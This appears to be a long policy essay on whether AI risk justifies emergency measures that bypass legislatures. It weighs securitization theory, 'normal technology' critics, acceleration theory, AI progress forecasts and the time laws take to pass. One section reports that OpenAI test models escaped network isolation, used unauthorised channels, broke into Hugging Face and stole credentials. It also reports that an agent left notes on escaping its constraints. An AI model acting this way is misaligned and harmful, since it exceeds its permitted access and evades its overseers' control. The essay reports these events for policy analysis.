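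One study found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes possible future harms and favours precaution and regulation. Regulation accounted for about 20% of the codes assigned to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and militarization for under 2%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation accounted for about 3% and militarization for about 11%. That report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientists' statements, though not Aschenbrenner's, treated humanity as the thing to protect.

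Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk language because it fits ordinary policymaking and makes international agreement easier. They accept that it has its own drawback, since people may come to feel permanently insecure.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a small sample, and part of the contrast they find comes from comparing different kinds of documents. An order that gives instructions to agencies will mention regulation often, and a commission on national security will mention rivals. Word counts alone also do not determine how a text is classified. The extinction statement contains the word "risk" and not "threat", but they put it in the threat group because it compares AI to nuclear war.

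A bigger difficulty is that the language politicians use does not show whether they bypassed the legislature. The critics' example of ordinary risk management is the reporting rule for developers that Biden imposed by executive order. Sanders used far more frightening language and asked for a vote. To tell whether a proposal is a shortcut, a reader has to look at the procedure, because officials can also bypass the public while speaking calmly.

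Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. They then scored each pair, using the formula

score = ln[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y),

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words meet no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. Chance would put them together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 5%, the score is ln 5 divided by −ln 0.05, or about 0.54.

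The word most closely tied to safety was "health" (0.52) in the European texts, "robustness" (0.38) in the American texts, and "stability" (0.24) in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If so, governments that all say they want AI safety may agree on very little, and a shared sense of emergency would not lead them to adopt the same rules.

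The European result has plenty of evidence behind it, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, and if the window moves one word at a time, as such windows usually do, a word used once appears in exactly 15. The link may therefore come from one sentence. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a difference in vocabulary may look like a difference in policy.

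Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match what officials do. They also assume that all three governments have securitized AI. Under the 1998 definition, that is doubtful for the EU, which passed its AI Act by ordinary legislation.

### Does talk of superintelligence displace present harms?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. But they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then debate how to control it instead of asking whether they want it and who should build it.

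They also object to the arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future lives gives a result that no present injustice can outweigh. The opening inequality has the same flaw when L has no limit. Müller and Spielkamp add that such calculations give more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies and leave them unable to cooperate, so that the world could not deal with a catastrophe. They think this path to disaster is about as plausible as an AI escaping control, but harder to model.

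O'Sullivan's Noema essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the warnings as a way of gaining power. He argues that people who build AI while warning about it present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, and so avoid questions about warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance or air pollution from a data centre in Memphis. In his view, rivalry with China has a similar effect, because it makes speed look safe and caution look reckless. His examples illustrate Hansen's point about who gets to speak, since the Senate hears chief executives who warn of extinction but seldom hears warehouse workers.

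O'Sullivan's history of the idea, from Cold War strategists to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, explains how it became influential but doesn't show that it is false. Neither he nor AlgorithmWatch measures how much attention it takes from other harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim that it distracts from those harms. People who read headlines about AI catastrophes worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about readers, but the experiments didn't test officials and donors, who have limited time and money to divide and are the people O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch mainly have in mind.

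### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the emergency on different grounds. In "AI as Normal Technology", published on their site AI Snake Oil in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades and to remain a tool that people can control. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by increasing inequality.

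In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what makes an intervention extraordinary. It is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal governance through emergency declarations or executive orders. They do not rule out such interventions, but they want stronger reasons for each of these features that an intervention has.

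The order against Fable 5 meets all three parts of the definition. Officials acted on a report of a jailbreak before anyone had shown that it caused harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Congress had no part in the decision. Sanders's bill would also act in advance and restrict companies as well as criminals, but it would go through Congress. This definition is more useful here than a count of threat words because it requires checking separately whether the public was bypassed.

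Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and that defenders learned to use them first or better. They would fund similar work in hospitals, schools and power grids, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are so close behind.

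Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and spend money, and agencies to work together. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at this, and that this weakness makes action by the president alone look attractive. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures. So they too rely on Congress moving faster than it has so far.

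*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Its writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, but for nearly the opposite reason. The writer argues that because AI is so unusual, America must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. People who disagree about whether there is an emergency can therefore oppose the same restrictions.

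### A threat can be constructed and real

Securitization theory describes how audiences come to accept a claim of danger, whether the claim is true or false. The American government persuaded Congress in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the British government persuaded Parliament of the same in 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Scientists persuaded governments that the ozone layer was in danger, and they were right. Audiences also ignore true warnings, as most governments did when experts warned for years that a pandemic was likely.

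The theory therefore gives no estimate of p, the chance that the harm arrives first. If a speaker gains power by sounding the alarm, critics have good reason to check the speaker's evidence, but they still have to check it. Reassuring claims need the same check, because if calling AI an emergency is a political act, so is calling it normal, and a company that dislikes regulation gains when AI is seen as normal.

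The theory is more useful for examining the step from claiming a danger to justifying particular measures. An audience can accept that AI is dangerous without accepting that only a president or a laboratory can respond, but speakers who want to bypass public deliberation often make both claims together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. According to early accounts, the models were trying to get the answers to a test. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the intruder stole cloud and other internal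 credentials, although Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Some people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous because OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and law enforcement became involved. Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models, also gave its own account of the intrusion. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt in development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability. The company did not answer when Platformer asked whether this model had reached that level, though a company trying to promote a dangerous product would probably have said yes.

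Others replied that software has no intentions. That may be true, but the company that lost its credentials was no better off for it.

The incident makes it much harder to say that the danger is mainly rhetoric. O'Sullivan contrasts real suffering with superintelligence, which is still theoretical, but AI systems acting against their makers' wishes have now harmed an outside company. Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, also reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints, but could not establish a link between the notes and the attack.

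Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that the attack should alarm security teams, though not for the reasons OpenAI suggested. OpenAI ran a dangerous test without enough isolation or monitoring. The incident doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, or that officials must bypass the public. A legislature can require isolation and monitoring, as it does for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

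For Narayanan and Kapoor, the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked questions about malware, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese model. Forlini (2026) reported the company's complaint at the time in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and Platformer adds that the Trump administration had made such limits a condition of releasing the models. Limits meant to protect the country had thus hampered the victim of an attack. The case also fits badly with the idea of a race between two nations, since an American company's agents attacked another American company, which used Chinese software to defend itself.

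Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control, but for several days nobody controlled these agents. The two could answer that OpenAI was careless and that careful companies would do better. If break-ins stop once companies tighten their controls, AI will look more like other hazardous technologies. But the comparison with electricity will be hard to defend if break-ins continue despite controls that experts thought adequate.

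Outsiders need to know what happened to judge this. Two weeks after the attack, Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share far more detail so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its statement about a month later, at a time it chose. The Utah bill that the White House called unfixable would have given the largest developers 15 days to report an incident.

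## Whether democracy is too slow for fast technology

Someone who doubts that AI is an emergency may still think legislatures will never keep up with it. Legal scholars who write about the pacing problem usually blame particular obstacles, such as gridlock. Some social theorists are more pessimistic, arguing that modern societies have been speeding up for about two centuries and that democracy cannot speed up with them and remain democratic. If they are right, electing better legislators would not help much.

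This theory claims that democracy is slow, that it has become slower (at least compared with the society around it), and that its slowness makes its decisions worse. Each claim needs different evidence. People who want to bypass public deliberation need to support the first and third claims, but the theorists mostly offer reasons to believe the second.

### Rosa's three forms of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa developed the most influential version of the theory, which he calls social acceleration. In *What Is Social Acceleration?* (2013), he defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time, such as kilometres per hour, jobs per working life or tasks per day. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. Social change accelerates when people switch jobs, partners and political parties more often, although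 nobody intends this. The pace of life accelerates when people fit more into each day by hurrying, skipping breaks or doing two things at once.

Technical acceleration shortens tasks, so it should give people more free time. Rosa points out that time becomes scarce only when people add tasks faster than technology shortens them. If a commuter travels twice as fast but three times as far, the journey takes 50% longer. He cites a 1975 American study of 2,406 people, in which owners of dishwashers spent a minute more at home each day than people without one, and owners of washing machines four minutes more. This is weak evidence that owning the machines used up the time they saved, since people with a lot of washing are the most likely to buy a washing machine.

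The same arithmetic applies to a legislature. Suppose a committee once handled 10 technology bills a year and spent four weeks on each, for a total of 40 weeks. Better staff and software now let it finish a bill in two weeks, but 30 bills arrive each year. Although the committee works twice as fast, it would need 60 weeks a year to handle them all, so it must drop some bills, rush them or leave the decisions to someone else. Unlike a busy person, a legislature can add committees that work at the same time. The harder limit is the attention of citizens, who cannot follow three times as many debates.

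The Aarhus University political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, explains how Rosa thinks the three forms of acceleration drive one another. People who are short of time adopt technology that saves it. The technology changes how they work and live, and they hurry to keep up, which leaves them short of time again. An office that buys AI software to save time might end up short of time again if its staff had to retrain every year. Rosa also names an outside force behind each form. Competition between companies drives technology, and people's rising expectations drive the pace of life. Social change speeds up because modern societies divide into specialised spheres, such as science, markets and law, which each develop in their own way.

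### Politics out of step

In his 1997 essay "What Time Is It?", the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin wrote that political time is "out of synch" with the economy and popular culture. Companies and entertainers make money by replacing old things with new ones, while citizens who disagree have to hear one another out and work through their differences, a process no invention has made much faster.

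Rosa calls this mismatch desynchronisation. The political theorist Michael Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, quotes Rosa's warning that change may have become too fast for "existing democratic institutions" to steer. A parliament can vote in minutes, but Rosa means that forming a collective will is slow, because people need to work out what they want before they vote. Van Kersbergen adds that rapid change makes the future harder to predict and increases the number of decisions a legislature must make, which leaves less time for each. His example in Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?* is AI, which has sometimes advanced rapidly before regulators had begun to draft a law.

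Andreas Schäfer writes in *Infinite Acceleration?* that the theory leaves politicians with two bad options. They can hurry their own decisions and deliberate less, or they can use the state's authority to slow down everything else and lose efficiency. Sanders and Casar's bill to halt advanced AI development is an attempt at the second.

Rosa and Wolin fear that citizens are losing control, so they do not recommend bypassing legislatures. Someone who does recommend it could still use their diagnosis to argue that citizens have already lost control of technology and would therefore lose nothing if legislatures were bypassed. That would follow only if citizens could never regain control.

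### Scheuerman and White on routine emergencies

William Scheuerman, a political scientist at Indiana University, applies the theory of social acceleration to constitutions. Rhuthmos' *W. Scheuerman, Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2016) explains that the separation of powers combined a quick executive with a more deliberate legislature and courts. Legislators were to make general rules for the future, while judges ruled on past events and the executive dealt with the present. This worked in the age of the horse and buggy. When society speeds up, more problems seem to need an immediate answer, and legislators find it harder to write rules that will still make sense in ten years. Power then drifts to the executive even if nobody sets out to seize it. Scheuerman sees this drift as a fault and wants to adapt liberal democracy to a faster society, whereas Posner and Vermeule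 think courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency.

Scheuerman's historical evidence comes from emergency powers over the economy. In *The Economic State of Emergency*, Scheuerman (2000) notes that nineteenth-century governments mostly declared emergencies over physical threats such as invasion and rebellion. During the Depression, governments began to treat economic crises the same way. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt asked for power "to wage a war against the emergency", as great as he would have if a foreign enemy invaded. Richard Nixon declared a national emergency to end a postal strike in 1970 and another over the balance of payments a year later. Scheuerman concludes that emergency economic rule has become more or less permanent in many democracies.

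He then rejects several other explanations. Governments of the left and the right have used these powers, in rich and poor countries and in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Leaders have used them when a divided legislature was paralysed, as in Germany in the early 1930s, but also when they had strong support, as Roosevelt did. Scheuerman thinks the best explanation is a capitalist economy in which everything happens faster.

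But the governments of those countries also all took on far more responsibility for the economy during the same century, and a government with more to manage will make more quick decisions even if nothing speeds up. Scheuerman's own history also includes a case that speed doesn't explain well. Between the Civil War and the New Deal, American governors often used martial law to break strikes, mainly to please business.

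The June 2026 order against Fable 5 fits his theory better. The Commerce Department used an existing power to deal with a new kind of product, without involving Congress. Van Kersbergen's example of political speed is less convincing. Aarhus University says President Trump issued 140 executive orders in his first 100 days, without input from Congress. But many of those orders concerned matters such as immigration and federal staffing, which were not changing too fast for legislators. A president may bypass Congress simply because he expects to get more of what he wants that way.

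Jonathan White (2019), in *Politics of last resort*, finds the same habit in the European Union, where leaders justified unusual measures on emergency lending, border control and Brexit as responses to a crisis. But he thinks they do this because their authority is weak. The EU scatters executive power among many bodies, private economic power has grown, and leaders have looser ties to voters than they once did. Leaders who lack the authority to act in the ordinary way say they have no choice. Populists then copy them by claiming that necessity gives them a right to disobey.

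If White is right, stronger ties between leaders and voters might end government by emergency, but a slower economy would not. His explanation is compatible with Scheuerman's. In the euro crisis, markets moved quickly and EU leaders lacked settled powers to respond, so this case alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

### Who sets the tempo?

Saward thinks the idea of desynchronisation "badly oversimplifies" because it neglects what governments and politicians do. He sorts problems by how fast they move and by whether they lie within one country's jurisdiction. Governments can regulate some fast things, such as domestic private investment decisions, but struggle with some very slow ones, including ageing populations and global warming. Refugee boats approach Australia slowly, yet successive Australian governments have found them a very hard problem. Saward concludes that we can't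 draw general conclusions from speed alone.

AI offers some support for the idea that jurisdiction can matter more than speed. The White House got Fable 5 taken offline within a day, but it could not have shut off the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 however quickly it acted.

But the fact that some slow problems are hard doesn't show that speed makes no difference. Global warming would probably be even harder to deal with if it all happened in five years. Rosa's theory is about a general tendency, so a few exceptions can't refute it.

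Saward's argument is stronger for politicians, because they decide much of the timetable themselves. They can call a vote, make a deadline seem urgent or let a bill wait. They can also work faster or slower than they appear to. A mayor may announce an immediate response and then consult widely before she decides, or calm the public while she quickly settles the matter in private. Citizens can also demand a different pace, as Spanish protesters against austerity did when they said they would "go slowly because we are going to go far".

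Political choices, not slow procedures, blocked some recent efforts to legislate on AI in the United States. Mike Johnson refused an emergency session, and the Utah bill on AI safety plans died after the White House objected. A quicker procedure would not have helped either effort, because the people with the power to proceed did not want to.

*The Need for Speed*, a study of Danish government papers on digitalisation from 2015 to 2020, found that officials can change their minds about whether they have any choice. Until the middle of 2018, the papers often described technology as accelerating inevitably, so that Denmark had to adapt. After that, although technology had not slowed down, they paid more attention to non-economic values and aimed to influence the technology. The study is good evidence that governments don't have to describe technological change as inevitable, but not that Denmark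 succeeded in influencing it.

Saward also objects that acceleration theorists treat representative government as the only kind of democracy. He sees democracy as something people design, with different speeds for different purposes. But some of the slowness has a purpose. A designer can remove a pointless delay between two hearings, but people still need time to change their minds.

Schäfer suggests that people may do some of the thinking behind a quick decision years earlier. He uses the term "democratic archive" for the media and other institutions that preserve knowledge and arguments from earlier political conflicts. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, so when their government decided to abandon it after the Fukushima disaster, it could draw on existing scenarios and positions. Schäfer judges that decision both very quick and legitimate. The euro rescue package of 2011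 was also quick, but he thinks its legitimacy suffered because the conflict was new and the archive held almost nothing on it.

The comparison has only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Germany could choose its own energy policy, whereas a euro rescue depended on other governments and had to satisfy nervous investors. Still, Schäfer's idea gives legislators a good reason to argue about AI before they are ready to act. Even a failed bill produces definitions, testimony and objections that legislators can use in the next one. Some of this material will go out of date as AI changes, but arguments about who should be liable for harm will stay relevant longer than arguments about a particular model.

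### What researchers have measured

Filip Vostal (2021), in *Social Acceleration*, calls some of the theory's claims "inflationary", meaning overdramatic but not necessarily wrong. He cites time diaries, in which people record what they do through the day. These show that total hours of paid and unpaid work in the United States and Western Europe changed little over about 50 years, and if anything fell. People may say they are busy partly because it makes them look important. Time pressure also varies a good deal, for example between a single mother and a well-paid professional, and people who lose their jobs may have far more time than they want.

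Rosa's 2013 reply is that people can live at a faster pace without working longer hours if they do two things at once or cut out short breaks, and that diaries record this poorly. This may well be true, but it makes his claim about the pace of life hard to test.

Vostal does not dispute that technology has accelerated, and he offers no evidence about parliaments. The diary evidence is the part of his argument most relevant to democracy. If working hours have not risen, citizens have not lost the time they need to take part in politics, though other things may keep them from doing so.

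Van Kersbergen's more basic criticism is that Rosa will not say that any of the three forms or the outside forces comes first, so nobody can tell what evidence would count against him. For simplicity, Rosa starts the circle with the shortage of time, but then he has to explain where the shortage came from. Van Kersbergen proposes to treat technology as the main cause, though not the only one. He notes that politics affects technology too, and expects the EU's AI Act to influence the design of AI systems.

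He now leads SLOMODEMO, short for slow-motion democracy, a five-year project with a grant of 18.6 million Danish kroner from the European Research Council. According to Aarhus University's *Slow-Motion Democracy*, the researchers will measure the pace of technology, social change and daily life from 2000 to 2024 in Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They will study whether laws go out of date faster than they used to, and whether some constitutions make it easier to respond in time. In surveys and laboratory experiments, they will ask citizens and politicians to choose between quick solutions and democratic procedure.

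The project's website had no published results in May 2026, and *Slow-motion democracy in a fast-moving world*, the EU's CORDIS record of the grant, listed none in June, so there is still no good measurement of whether democracies are falling further behind. With only eight countries, the researchers will struggle to separate the effect of a constitution from other differences between countries such as Switzerland and India. They also leave out crises such as wars and pandemics, so their findings should help more with ordinary AI regulation than with the sudden catastrophe that some advocates of bypassing public deliberation fear. The researchers' main question is how and when acceleration harms democratic problem solving, so they assume that it sometimes does.

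### Does slowness make decisions worse?

Even if the project found that democracies had fallen behind, their decisions would not necessarily be worse. Jan Zielonka (2023), in *The challenge of instant democracy*, believes that democracy must adapt to high speed or die, and complains that Europe has been governed in a rush and largely by decree. He wants democratic participation to be quicker and partly online, not reduced. But he also points out that acting quickly doesn't help if the decision is wrong. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, a think-tank briefing on the European Commission's plans to simplify and speed up its regulation, argues that the central problem of EU lawmaking is the poor quality of the laws.

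Delaying a decision gives people more time to find mistakes, but it also leaves more time for the harm to occur. In the opening section's invented example, the year-long procedure was better than the three-month one only if a lasting wrong decision was more than about 1.7 times as bad as the harm. Further delay makes a decision worse once it no longer prevents enough mistakes to outweigh the added risk of harm, and that point depends on the subject.

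The time a legislature takes to correct a law may matter more than the time it takes to pass one. Congress widened the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1996, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 25 years later. A quicker vote in Congress would not have shortened that wait. Someone who worries that AI changes too fast for legislation should ask how soon legislators must review a law, as well as how soon they can pass it. The same applies to emergency decrees, which officials can issue in an afternoon and leave in force for decades.

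## How much time there is

Legislators can choose their own pace up to a point, but an urgency argument can still be right if the harm will arrive before they finish. Whether the harm will arrive first depends on how fast AI is improving, how close the danger is, and how long it takes to make laws.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks so that it can time them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that METR expects the model to complete in half of its attempts. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

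*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. In January 2026 METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and in May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated about four months.

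These figures are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end implies that the horizon has doubled about every five months since o1, and the high end about every two months. The best models now solve even some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable. In early September, the newest model on its chart was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May.

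The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. According to a note by METR (2026), horizons for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and one 2025 model could manage only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing of substance because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased group of people. The second complaint affects the length of the horizons more than the trend. If everyone METR timed was twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

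Models do less well on real work. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which write and run code on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

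Naam uses such records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that popular forecasts far overstate the pace of AI progress. He calculates that agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if agents improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, their performance on real work would lag by about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, but that is harder to establish because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved.

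### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

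The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. They saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but were not confident about that.

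Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

There are several reasons to think the speed-up is smaller, or less general, than a doubling:

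- The index behind the estimate favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR raised both points itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
- When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
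- OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the same index, compared with 14 for the industry since late 2024. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both figures, which imply a speed-up of only about 17%.
- Naam notes that Anthropic began behind its rivals, so some of its acceleration was catching up.

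Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Even a true doubling would not be a self-sustaining loop, in which each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner without extra human effort. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the research work *k* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*) times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but if *k* is 12, research doubles in speed when AI does about 55% of the work. Infinitely fast AI doing that share would make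 research only 2.2 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work.

The remaining work includes choosing which ideas to try. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind their latest models, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. People may not keep this advantage for long, since METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

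### Forecasts from one year to mid-century

The shortest forecasts come from extrapolating these trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data shows AI research nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

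Other forecasts allow much more time. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047, if it comes this century. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

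These forecasters are partly answering different questions. To count as AGI in the institute's survey, a system must beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research, or attack a power grid, long before it met that standard. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July fell far short of it. Advocates of waiting therefore can't assume that the danger begins in 2050, and advocates of shortcuts can't assume that a catastrophe will happen as soon as AI research is automated.

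In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act before it was too late, Common Dreams reports. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" would have great consequence for the future. Neither gave a calculation, and "maybe a year" is a rough judgement. Hinton was also urging legislators to act rather than stand aside. By his estimate, the Congress that meets in January 2027 would have about eight months.

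### How long laws take

The table gives the time from the first official proposal or bill to signature, or to entry into force for the EU. The last column shows how much AI's time horizon would grow over the same period if it doubled every four months, roughly the current rate.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or in force | Time | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 39 months | 900-fold |
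| EU delay to parts of the AI Act | 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 months | 4-fold |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 9 months | 4.5-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | 5-fold |
| Take It Down Act (US) | 16 January 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 4 months | 2-fold |
| Patriot Act (US) | 19 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 37 days | 23% |
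| Bank rescue (US) | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 days | 8% |
| Pandemic relief act (US) | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days | 5% |
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | Same day | None |

Both state laws took less time than the year Hinton allowed. An act on the EU's timetable would miss that deadline by more than two years.

Passing a law is only part of the delay, since companies need time to comply and agencies need staff. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, more than a year after the governor signed it. In the EU, the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, and the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A legislature that voted in an afternoon,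 or a president who issued the same rules by decree, would still have to wait for such standards.

The crisis laws are a generous comparison for how quickly legislatures could regulate AI. They are famous partly because they passed quickly, and they mostly moved money or widened existing powers, which is easier than writing rules for a new technology. The comparison also doesn't consider how well the laws worked.

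### Is AI law slow because of procedure or disagreement?

EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, almost 32 months after the proposal. Checking the text, holding the final votes and publishing the law took nearly eight more months. So about four-fifths of the time went on reaching a position that governments and the European Parliament could accept, and the rest on formalities after the main disputes were over. When the same institutions later agreed that companies needed more time, they changed the law in eight months.

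California's experience also points to disagreement as the cause of delay. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a frontier AI bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. In between, an expert group that Newsom had convened published recommendations, and Wiener drew on them to add transparency rules. The procedure was the same both times, but the bill's content and level of support had changed.

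Congress can also act on AI when its members agree. The Take It Down Act requires websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. The House passed it 409 to 2.

Procedure matters more when the parties disagree. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a minority can stop a bill that most senators support. But abolishing the filibuster would not have saved the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws. It was part of a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority, and supporters of the freeze could not find even 50 votes, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

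Why Congress is slow matters to the urgency argument. If it is slow because members have irreconcilable views about how much risk to accept, a president who acts alone overrules some of them without ending the disagreement. If it is slow because committees lack time or staff, legislators can fix that without taking the decision away from anyone.

### Deadlines that have already passed

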